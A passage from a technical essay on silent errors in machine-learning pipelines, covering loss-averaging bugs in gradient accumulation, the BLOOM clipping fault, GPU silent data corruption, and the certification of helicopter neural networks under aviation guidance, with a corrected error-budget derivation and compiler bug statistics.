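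For language models, it often wasn't. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by a company that makes training software, traced the difference to the way libraries averaged the loss. For two small batches, let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the summed losses and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of tokens that count towards them. A single large batch gives

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

The libraries instead averaged within each small batch and then took the average of those averages:

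L′ = ½ · (ℓ₁ / m₁ + ℓ₂ / m₂)

The two formulas agree if both batches have the same number of tokens. Suppose instead that one has 10 tokens and the other has 90 (the figures are made up):

| | Short batch | Long batch | Correct result | Average of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| Summed loss | 30 | 90 | 120 | |
| Average loss | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Average gradient for one weight | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

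The faulty loss is 2.0 instead of 1.2, and the gradient in the last row has the wrong sign. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so this weight goes down when it should go up. Each token in the short batch has nine times as much influence as a token in the long one, although all 100 tokens should count equally.

In Unsloth's trials, splitting the same batch into more pieces always raised the reported loss. The post also includes a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every text has the same summed loss. The faulty loss would be too low if the short batch in the table had the lower average. Unsloth also found that the weights' distance from those of a full-batch run grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the pieces got smaller, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone. The post does not report whether the resulting models did worse at any task.

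One researcher noticed the problem in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024. In between, the arrays had the right shapes, the numbers were finite and the loss fell, so the usual warning signs were missing. A test with texts of equal length would have passed. A tutorial for Accelerate, another Hugging Face library, divides each batch's loss by the number of accumulation steps, which is correct for batches of equal size containing images with one label each.

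People who noticed a difference had a harmless explanation for it. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user reported first-step losses of 4.095 and 4.098 for two ways of splitting the same 64 examples. Many people suspected that such a small gap came from rounding, until researchers repeated the sums in 32-bit arithmetic and the gap remained. In a Hugging Face thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was wrong and was told it was the natural extension of the usual loss. Most users also had no full-batch run to compare with, because they were using accumulation for batches that did not fit in memory.

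The remedy is to count the tokens in all the small batches first and divide by the total. Unsloth and Hugging Face had corrected Hugging Face's training code by 17 October 2024, but developers kept finding related errors. In May 2026 the library's developers corrected the count itself with *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*. A 10-token text gives a language model only nine next tokens to predict, and the old code apparently counted ten. In August 2026 the developers of DeepSpeed, a library for training on many chips at once, merged *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*. When a loss combined two passes through a model, DeepSpeed had divided only one of the two gradients by the number of accumulation steps, so with four steps the other gradient was four times too large.

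### The BLOOM fault and checks learned from healthy runs

An earlier DeepSpeed bug affected BLOOM, one of the largest open models of its time, with 176 billion weights. Its training took about three and a half months, from March to July 2022, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong. The run used 384 GPUs, the graphics chips on which most large models train. The team split most layers between several GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of some small layers that normalise intermediate results. These copies have to stay identical.

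The fault was in gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient that is too large. DeepSpeed's optimizer, the code that updates the weights, clipped the gradients of the copied layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and their weights diverged. The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy. The damage would have appeared when engineers merged the copies into a single file, because the merged model had never run in training. BLOOM's developers found the fault after 10 days, while investigating another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced it in a small model, merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000.

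A rule requiring copied weights to stay equal would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, call such a rule a training invariant, and they built TrainCheck to find invariants automatically. TrainCheck wraps the functions of a training library in logging code and runs healthy example programs, such as official tutorials. It then creates candidate rules by filling in templates ("these two values are equal", "this call must include that event") with items from the logs. For each candidate, it separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails and looks for a condition that distinguishes them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

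In the healthy logs for the BLOOM case, the rule that weights are equal across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split across GPUs rather than copied. A filter that kept only frequently true rules would have discarded this one. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for weights that the library marks as unsplit, and kept it with that condition. Two GPUs were enough to learn the rule.

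To test the method, the group reproduced 20 known silent errors. TrainCheck caught 18 of them, all within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. The two it missed were a miscounted number of steps that ended training early and a fault in the code that saves the model. In the BLOOM reproduction, clipping first took effect in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported the error in the third. Detectors that watch the loss and accuracy for spikes or stalls caught two errors in total, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning.

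The group also applied the rules to unresolved user complaints and found six new bugs, three of which developers have since fixed. In one case, a user had created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs. The preparation replaced the model's weights with new ones, so the optimizer had nothing useful to update and the model stopped learning. TrainCheck's false alarm rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when it had five or six examples to learn from. However, 48 of the 100 violations it reported in the optimizer case were irrelevant. TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2% on realistic workloads.

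TrainCheck would probably have missed the accumulation bug. It records weights and gradients as fingerprints, which show whether two arrays are equal but not whether a gradient is too large. It also learns what is normal from official examples, many of which would have contained the same wrong average.

This can be avoided by comparing the training code with something independent of it. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system at Amazon that does this before a long run starts. One of its checks recomputes the loss as an average over all trained tokens, which is the calculation the libraries got wrong. Another runs a single training step in the framework and in the model's own reference code, and measures the relative difference between the gradients:

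s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The step fails if s is more than four times the measured noise. The ratio of s to the noise was at most 3.44 where Wen and colleagues knew of no defect, and at least 4.35 in the failing steps with known defects. The margin is narrow, and a weaker defect could pass.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline examined five recent language models in three frameworks and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed checks for stable training. In one of these cases, the software that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of the output matrices in all 32 experts, the subnetworks the model chooses from for each token. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell during training.

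Another run stored its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Because of rounding, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight changed by a typical update of 0.000005 rounds back to its starting value. In reinforcement learning, the software that generates a model's practice answers may also round differently from the software that trains on them.

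### Chips that compute wrongly without an alarm

Correct software can still train a model incorrectly if it runs on a defective chip. In silent data corruption, the hardware returns a wrong result and reports no error. Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers, but not the circuits that multiply and add them. Adept, an AI company, gave an early account of the problem in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (2023). Its memory error counters showed nothing unusual even though calculations were going wrong. Its engineers looked for the faulty machine by running a job that should give identical results on every machine and checking which one differed.

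*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often silent errors occur. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the paper's detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three led to visible failures. The average is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models is similar, at one every week or two. Incidents at ByteDance fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as the company removed faulty chips.

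Testing chips beforehand misses many of the defective ones. The manufacturer's diagnostics identified two of eight faulty machines, while ByteDance's detector identified all eight. The machines had already passed screening before they joined the cluster, which biases the comparison somewhat against the diagnostics. But *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) also reports that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Many faults occur only with particular input values, and some defective chips get the same calculation right almost every time. ByteDance's engineers once restarted a run ten times from the same saved state, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps.

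Chips also wear out. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied, 25% appeared in tests before deployment and 40% around a year after deployment. Their sample of 23 GPUs probably contains too few silent faults, since 13 of the GPUs were found because they interrupted a training job.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on the model by pairing each of 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training program with deterministic arithmetic, so any difference came from the hardware. In a single step, the error in the gradient was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the loss curves were nearly identical while the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine ran without error for 450 steps before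 its weights began to drift.

The group also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. On a set of mathematics questions, the model from the first faulty machine scored 36.8%, against 37.2% for the healthy one, but the two gave different answers to 42% of the questions. Ordinary randomness can produce a larger difference, since changing only the order of the training examples on the healthy machine altered 57% of the answers. A few fine-tuning runs had sudden spikes in the loss. Most recovered, but one spike came near the end of a run, and that model scored zero on its test.

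The damage seems to depend on the training run as well as the chip. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) links it to the stability of the training and the size of the model. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two small language models. They found that in the forward pass, when the model computes its output, the effect depended on the fault's location, and faults in the part of the attention mechanism that decides which tokens are relevant to each other had lasting effects.

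Lei and colleagues use two methods to detect faults during a run. Training already computes some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the two copies should match bit for bit. For a matrix product C = AB, they use a checksum. If **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the result, and the right side gets the same sums without computing C. Ma and colleagues had found checksums unreliable for this purpose, but Lei and colleagues got them to work by adding up the 32-bit intermediate values before the chip rounded them to 16 bits. If a result looks suspicious, the system repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In production, the system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it computes checksums for just a sample of operations.

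One simple repair after an alarm is to recompute the latest training step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

### Whether only the finished model matters

EASA's preference for evidence from the finished model, taken further, would mean ignoring silent errors altogether. By that reasoning, a chip's miscalculation during training does not matter if the model passes its tests, because a different random seed would also have produced different weights.

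For defective chips, the measurements largely support this view. Most of the faulty machines did no more harm than a change in the order of the data, and any test would have rejected the model that scored zero. Tests would catch some software errors just as easily. Plumbline found that one framework did not train GLM-5.3-Flash on the token that ends a reply, and a tester would soon notice that a model was failing to end its replies.

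But a software error usually recurs at every step and can push the model in the same direction throughout training. Tests can miss the resulting damage because they cover only a sample of the model's behaviour. In the example above, the accumulation bug gave too little weight to the longer batch. A model trained that way might do well on short questions and worse on long documents, and testers would notice only if their tests included long documents.

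Testers also need to know what score to expect. The bfloat16 run would have produced a model that improved less than it should have, but without a correctly trained model for comparison, the team might have blamed its data. This hardly matters for a runway sign classifier, because if it meets its requirements in every relevant condition, the lost improvement is not a safety problem. The objection is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, which has no comparably complete list of requirements.

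Waiting until the final tests to find errors can also waste a lot of computing time. Wen and colleagues cite a study of failures on a Microsoft platform in which failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the sample but 81% of the wasted GPU time.

### What tool qualification could have caught

Qualification would plausibly have caught the accumulation bug. The documentation implies that four batches of 8 should give the same update as one batch of 32, and a test of this requirement with texts of unequal length would have failed. However, a test with texts of equal length could run the same lines of code and pass, so the statement coverage that DO-330 requires at TQL-3 would not necessarily have led anyone to test unequal lengths. The answer in the Hugging Face forum also suggests that a reasonable engineer could have written the wrong average into the requirement.

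Qualification could also have caught the BLOOM fault, because it covers the configuration that a project uses. The test would have needed at least two GPUs, a layer copied on both and a gradient large enough to trigger clipping. The swapped matrices and the lost bfloat16 updates would have been easier to catch, since a single load or a single step reveals them. But 27 of Plumbline's 61 problems came from other libraries that the frameworks depend on, so a project that qualified only the framework could have missed those problems.

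Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors and traced 32% to users' own code and settings and another 32% to the frameworks. A qualified framework would still run with a badly chosen setting or a missing function call. Checks like TrainCheck's can catch some of these user errors during training.

Training runs need checks for defective chips because a GPU can pass every test on the day of qualification and start making errors a year later. These checks can also catch software faults that appear only with particular data. Lei and colleagues' detector once raised an alarm because the training framework had read invalid input and written outside its assigned memory.

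A project with a small network, such as the runway sign classifier, could train it twice on different machines with deterministic settings and compare the weights bit for bit. Zheng and colleagues measured no meaningful slowdown from deterministic training. A mismatch would point to a faulty chip. The comparison would miss any bug in the framework, because both runs would share it.

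## Two helicopter models replicated on a flight computer

A trained network has to be turned into code for an aircraft computer, and the Munich group never compared its networks with such code. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for two networks, one that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight and one that estimates loads on the aircraft. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research agency ONERA, also worked out how much an implementation can differ from the trained model before the earlier test results stop being valid. Their evidence for ordinary 32-bit code is strong, but their formula for squared errors has a gap that affects the smaller number formats.

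### The trained model, its description and the target model

The ED-324 draft distinguishes three things that engineers often call "the model". The trained model is the network as it exists inside the training framework. Its outputs depend on the weights, the framework's routines and the computer they run on. The model description (MLMD) is a permanent record of the network, independent of the framework. It contains the operations, the flow of data between them and the final weights, and omits anything that matters only in training, such as the loss function. The target model is the implemented network together with the hardware, software and settings that run it, so the same C code on two processors counts as two target models.

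The description has to be unambiguous because the same term can refer to different calculations in different frameworks. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the windows don't fit the image exactly, the framework pads the edges with a number too low to be the largest in any window. Keras adds this padding only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides.

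For a row of three pixels with the values 1, 5 and 2, and windows two pixels wide, Keras compares 1 with 5, then 2 with the padding, and returns 5 and 2. PyTorch compares the padding with 1, then 5 with 2, and returns 1 and 5. A converter that translated "padding" in one framework directly into "padding" in the other would change the network, so Gauffriau and colleagues want the description to state the padding on every side. They chose NNEF, an exchange format with a formal specification and a human-readable text file. Valot and colleagues used ONNX because more tools support it, although it leaves some operations underspecified.

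Valot and colleagues' method avoids repeating every accuracy test on the target. It only requires the target to stay close enough to the trained model for the earlier test results to remain valid. A developer could instead make the results identical by reverse-engineering the framework and rebuilding each calculation. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the rebuilt calculations would match only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

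### From a formula to machine instructions

How close the target can get depends on how much detail the two models share. Valot and colleagues define four semantic levels, SL0 to SL3, and each level adds detail to the one before. The bird detector's aircraft score, 0.560 · x₁ − 0.139 · x₂, can illustrate them:

| Level | What it specifies | The aircraft score at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, in exact real numbers | The formula as written |
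| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit | Every value is a 32-bit floating-point number |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential | Multiply 0.560 by x₁ and round, multiply 0.139 by x₂ and round, subtract and round |
| SL3 | The instructions, registers and rounding rules of one machine | Do the second multiplication and the subtraction in a single instruction that rounds once |

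At SL1, the description must define what happens on overflow, such as the result of 127 + 1 in an 8-bit integer, whose maximum is 127. SL2 is necessary because the order of addition changes a floating-point sum, and because computers only approximate functions such as the exponential. Mathematical libraries usually do this with a polynomial, which may differ from one library to another. At SL3, the compiler's use of memory also matters, because some processors keep extra digits while a value stays in a register and lose them if the compiler runs out of registers and moves the value to memory.

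Two models that match at SL3 produce identical bits. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), a follow-up on the first of the two networks, tests for this by checking whether the trained and deployed models give exactly the same weight estimate for every input in the test dataset. The 32-bit version on the T1042, an NXP embedded processor that Valot and colleagues also used, fails because it uses fused multiply-add, the kind of instruction in the table's last row.

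For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, the product 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0088. This is the exact answer, but a model trained on a machine that rounds twice would have produced 0.01 on that machine.

In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues interpreted the ED-324 draft as aiming for exact reproduction of the trained model on the aircraft. The 2025 paper, which Claire Pagetti of ONERA also co-wrote, sets a weaker requirement. It defines an implementation as preserving the model's semantics if it follows the description and still meets every accuracy limit that the trained model met. Valot and colleagues write that an earlier study of exact replication, for a collision avoidance network, proved costly because so many parts of the training software affect the result.

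EASA's 2024 concept paper is compatible with the weaker reading. The agency asks developers to specify the tolerances they expect between the outputs of the trained and implemented models, which would be pointless if the outputs had to be identical. Developers may make changes during implementation, including to the arithmetic, as long as the model's behaviour stays within those tolerances. They must take any change with a larger effect back to the learning phase and verify it there.

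### How a limit becomes a margin

For each test input i, let δᵢ be the trained model's error (its output minus the true value) and εᵢ be the difference the implementation adds (the target's output minus the trained model's output). The target's error is then δᵢ + εᵢ.

If the designer has set a limit R for some measure of error, the method requires the trained model to meet a stricter limit, R − g, and every |εᵢ| to be at most ε. The budget g must be large enough that the target still meets R.

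For the largest error, the proof takes one line:

|δᵢ + εᵢ| ≤ |δᵢ| + |εᵢ| ≤ (R − g) + ε

If g = ε, the right side equals R, so the target meets the limit on every test input. The weight estimator's largest error was 0.55 and its limit was 1.0, so the implementation can add an error of up to about 0.45.

Bias is the average of the signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The target's bias is the trained model's bias plus the average of the εᵢ, and that average can't be larger in size than ε:

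|Bias₂| ≤ |Bias₁| + ε ≤ (R − g) + ε

Again, g = ε is enough. The paper's formula for the bias margin mistakenly subtracts the trained model's largest error from R, when it should subtract the model's bias. This would make the weight estimator's margin negative. The group's published margins match the correct formula.

The mean squared error (MSE) takes more work, because squaring the sum creates a cross term:

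MSE₂ = MSE₁ + mean(εᵢ²) + 2 · mean(εᵢ · δᵢ)

The second term on the right is at most ε². Valot and colleagues bound the average in the last term by ε · |Bias|, so their budget is

g = ε² + 2ε · |Bias|

The coefficient of determination, R² (unrelated to the limit R), relates the squared error to the natural variation of the true values y:

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(y)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Since higher is better, the trained model must exceed its limit by

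g = (ε² + 2ε · |Bias|) / Var(y)

The difference between the trained model's score and the limit is the largest budget available, and solving for ε turns it into a margin. These are the main values that Valot and colleagues obtained:

| Metric | Weight estimator | Limit | Margin ε | Loads model | Limit | Margin ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | ≤ 1.0 | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 0.053 | ≤ 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.033 | ≤ 0.06 | 0.026 |
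| Mean squared error | 0.005 | ≤ 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.002 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.088 |
| Bias | −0.017 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.012 | −0.0003 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.029 |
| R² | 0.841 | ≥ 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.821 | ≥ 0.8 | 0.015 |

An implementation must stay within the smallest margin, which comes from R² for both models. This margin is 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the loads model. The explained variance score gives the same margin for the loads model. The outputs appear to be scaled numbers rather than kilograms or newtons.

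These margins depend heavily on the limits. The designer of the weight estimator set the R² limit only 0.011 below the model's score, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the limit had been 0.80, the same formula would have given a margin of about 0.023 instead of 0.008. Therefore, a developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can make almost any number format pass.

The method also divides the work usefully. People with the true values check the trained model against the stricter limits, and the implementation engineers need only the description, the margin and a set of the trained model's outputs. The engineers could compare the two models on any number of recorded flights, including flights on which nobody measured the helicopter's weight. They could also adjust the number format without going back to the labelled test set, which avoids the repeated evaluation that Cima and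 colleagues warned about. The comparison can't replace the final accuracy test, because EASA, in its guidance, also asks for one on the implemented model.

Valot and colleagues also extend the method to classifiers, although neither helicopter model is one. They apply ε to the scores before the network picks the highest one, and count how many answers could be wrong in the worst case. An answer is safe if the top score leads by more than 2ε, because the top score can fall by ε while another rises by ε. In the bird detector, quantization moved each score by 0.0022. The aircraft score led by 0.0036, which is less than 2ε, or 0.0044, so the label was not safe, and it changed. For object detectors, they shift the corners of each predicted box by ε in whichever direction most reduces its overlap with the true box. They report no experiments with classifiers or object detectors.

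### Results by number format and processor

The weight estimator reads 20 measurements at each of 16 time steps. It passes them through three bidirectional LSTM layers, which process the sequence forwards and backwards while retaining information from one step to the next, and then through one ordinary layer. The loads model has three ordinary layers with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The group trained both models in Keras with 32-bit numbers and exported them to ONNX. It then had to modify the files because code generators accept only some ONNX operations.

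The group generated C code for the loads model with two open-source tools, onnx2c and ACETONE. Neither tool supports the LSTM layers in the weight estimator, so the group rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE and generated code from the SCADE design. It compiled all the code for the T1042 with optimisation turned off. To try other number formats, it modified ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and ran it on an Intel server. The T1042 ran only 32-bit versions, so the results for smaller formats show the effect of the arithmetic but not of the embedded hardware.

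The next table gives the largest difference between each target and its trained model, over 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the loads model:

| Number format | Platform | Weight estimator (ε = 0.008) | Loads model (ε = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 6 × 10⁻⁷, pass | – |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 7 × 10⁻⁷, pass | 3 × 10⁻⁷, pass |
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, pass | 7 × 10⁻⁷, pass with both generators |
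| FP16 | Server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | Server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| INT16 | Server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14 | Server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| INT12 | Server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| INT10 | Server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The 32-bit code on the T1042 differs from the trained model by an amount more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. For an output between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a difference of 7 × 10⁻⁷ is about a dozen steps in the last binary digit. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic barely brought the weight estimator's outputs closer to the trained model's. This makes sense because the trained model's outputs already contain 32-bit rounding errors, which a more precise calculation doesn't reproduce.

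FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, three more than BF16. BF16 uses those three bits to represent a wider range of numbers, which seems unnecessary for either helicopter model. Its rounding is eight times coarser than FP16's, and the measured differences are larger by roughly that factor. INT14 passes on one model and fails on the other, so a team can't rely on a format simply because it worked for a different network.

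The comparison covers the exporter, the manual changes, the code generator and the compiler at once. This is valuable because, as Valot and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can be sure that the converted model is equivalent to the original without a qualified converter, long experience with the converter or a review of its output. The follow-up adds such a review, in which people check the SCADE design against the ONNX description. But a comparison that starts at the network's inputs can't find errors in how those inputs are prepared, such as the bird detector's missing division by ten.

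The wide margin can also hide converter bugs. A bug that shifted the estimated weight by 0.001 would pass easily, although the difference would be more than 1,000 times the normal rounding error. Exact replication would catch it, because any difference counts as a failure. A team that accepts approximate replication could add a second, much stricter threshold as an alarm. If 32-bit code normally differs by less than 10⁻⁶, engineers should investigate a difference of 10⁻⁴ even though it is well within the margin.

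### The gap in the squared-error budget

The budget for squared errors relies on the claim that the average of εᵢ · δᵢ can't exceed ε · |Bias|. The paper's appendix states this without proof. The claim holds if the implementation adds the same difference to every output, because a constant can be taken outside the average. But rounding differences vary in size and sign, so the claim can fail.

A made-up example with two test samples shows this. The trained model is 0.1 too high on one and 0.1 too low on the other, so its bias is 0, its mean absolute error is 0.1 and its MSE is 0.01. The implementation adds 0.01 to the high output and subtracts 0.01 from the low one. Both errors grow to 0.11 and the MSE rises to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021. With ε = 0.01 and no bias, the paper's budget allows an increase of only 0.0001.

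In the worst case, every difference has the full size ε and the same sign as the trained model's error, which makes the average of εᵢ · δᵢ equal to ε · MAE. The correct budget for differences of any sign is therefore

g = ε² + 2ε · MAE

For the two samples, this gives exactly 0.0021. The mean absolute error (MAE) is never smaller than the size of the bias, and it can be much larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the MAE.

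The published figures are enough to recompute the weight estimator's R² margin. With ε = 0.008 and a bias of 0.017, the paper's formula corresponds to an allowed increase in MSE of 0.008² + 2 · 0.008 · 0.017 = 0.000336. With the MAE of 0.053 in place of the bias, the margin is the solution of

ε² + 0.106ε = 0.000336

which is ε ≈ 0.003. The loads model's margin shrinks even more, from 0.015 to about 0.003, because its bias is almost zero and the paper's formula barely counts the cross term.

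The 32-bit results still pass easily, since even the smaller margin is about 4,000 times the difference measured on the T1042. The largest difference for the weight estimator in FP16 is published as 0.003, which is rounded too coarsely to tell whether it passes. The other verdicts stay the same, although some passes become narrow.

The correction also makes sense of two results that look wrong. The paper marks BF16 and INT14 on the loads model as failing a margin of 0.015, although their printed differences are 10⁻². Both formats fail the corrected margin of 0.003. The mismatch with 0.015 probably arose because the group cut off digits instead of rounding, so a printed 10⁻² could stand for anything from 0.010 to just under 0.020. Elsewhere, the group subtracts a bias of 0.0003 from a limit of 0.03 and prints the result, 0.0297, as 0.029 instead of 0.030.

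The paper's formula is a reasonable estimate for ordinary rounding and may often be close enough in practice, but it is not a guarantee. If the rounding differences are unrelated to the trained model's errors, the average of εᵢ · δᵢ over thousands of samples will be close to the average difference times the bias, which stays within ε · |Bias|. But the two can be related. A model fitted to minimise squared error tends to underestimate the largest values, and an integer format that cuts off high intermediate results could lower the same outputs further.

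The margin for percentage error also needs care. Valot and colleagues give it as 0.009 for the weight estimator, but they define it relative to the output in their derivation. For an output of 0.7, which seems typical of this model, it allows an absolute difference of only about 0.006, less than the 0.008 they treat as the tightest margin.

Anyone with the test data could check whether FP16 meets the R² limit by calculating R² directly from the FP16 outputs. The paper reports only the largest differences. FP16 could fail the corrected margin and still meet the R² limit, because the margin is based on a worst case in which thousands of differences are all as large as possible and all lower R².

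### Inputs outside the test set

With the corrected budget, the argument is complete for the test set. If every difference on those samples is within the margin, the target meets the limits on them. In flight, however, the weight estimator will receive untested inputs, where the difference could be larger than any in the sample. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion. They sampled the trained model at the test inputs for simplicity and leave a sound proof of the margin to future research.

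By the 3/n rule used for the runway signs, 4,288 independent samples within the margin are consistent with a true rate of excesses of up to 0.07%. At that rate, an estimator producing one value per second would exceed the margin about once every 24 minutes. The samples are probably not fully independent, because consecutive moments of a flight resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

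For the 32-bit code this calculation is too pessimistic, because it ignores how far below the margin all the samples were. To exceed it, an unseen input would have to increase the rounding error several thousandfold, which is unlikely in a small network unless something overflows or a bug affects only certain inputs. In FP16, the weight estimator's error is already close to the corrected margin, so a slightly worse input could exceed it.

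A single difference above ε would hardly change an average such as R², but it could affect whether the model meets the limit on the largest error. Valot and colleagues suggest adding a probability to the model description, so that the developer must show that differences exceed ε with less than that probability. They note that this may require choosing inputs for this purpose. A test set is meant to represent normal operation, whereas the inputs that cause the largest rounding errors may be rare combinations of values. They therefore doubt that EASA's objective of testing the implemented model on the test dataset is enough to verify it.

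The follow-up describes a method that relates the number of test samples to the mean and variance of the estimator's absolute error. The method assumes that this error is normally distributed, which can be only approximately true because an absolute error is never negative. The assumption is least reliable for the rare large errors that matter here.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* also addresses overflow without relying on samples. It computes the range of values each intermediate layer can produce and shows that the chosen number format can hold them. This rules out one cause of sudden large differences but doesn't limit the accumulated rounding error. The follow-up also verifies that the sum of the weights' absolute values is below a reference total, apparently so that the range analysis would still apply to new weights. It seems to treat the weights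 as parameter data, an option the Munich group rejected as impossible to verify for a large network. Even if the range analysis held for new weights, engineers would have to measure the differences again, because rounding errors depend on the weights.

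## Converters, compilers and proofs that ignore rounding

The chain of tools worked well on the two small helicopter networks, but other users of such tools have filed bug reports describing failures.

### Crashes and silent wrong outputs

A converter that finishes normally but writes a wrong model is more dangerous than one that crashes, because only a comparison with the original will reveal the fault. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) counted 112 crashes and 65 wrong models among 200 resolved reports about the programs that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. About three quarters of the 200 faults arose in the step that replaces each of the framework's operations with an ONNX equivalent.

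The group also converted models itself and compared their outputs before and after. It counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as misbehaviour, and found it in 20 of 1,605 real models from Hugging Face and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated networks. This threshold is very strict. Rounding made the 32-bit helicopter code differ from its trained model by up to 7 × 10⁻⁷, so some of these cases may not be converter faults.

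More recent work has focused on compilers, especially PyTorch's own, which turns a model's Python code into optimised machine code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority, 138 of which concerned the compiler. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 123 fixed bugs in the same compiler's front end, which works out the network's operations from the Python code.

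Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, searched for new bugs instead. Their fuzzer generates random networks, runs them with and without the compiler, and reports any crash or mismatch. It found 25 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, ONNX Runtime and another compiler, TVM.

| Study | What it counted | Crashes | Silent wrong outputs | Other |
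|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | 200 reports on two ONNX converters | 112 | 65 | 23 |
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority reports on PyTorch's compiler | 58 | 57 | 23 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 bugs in that compiler's front end | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| Feng and colleagues | 25 new bugs in three compilers | 15 | 10 | 0 |

Silent errors make up between 23% and 41% of these samples. The true share is probably higher, because users report only the errors they notice. Fuzzers can also miss small errors. Feng and colleagues, for example, flagged a mismatch only if it exceeded both 0.001 and 1% of the value. Fuzzing still finds new bugs. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 previously unknown ones after two weeks of fuzzing, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime.

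One of the PyTorch bugs comes from a rule that is true in exact arithmetic. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the compiler replaced their sum with the constant 1.0. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the sum can be slightly below 1. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the original program then returns 0 and the compiled one returns 1. The compiled answer is arguably better, but it differs from what the developers tested.

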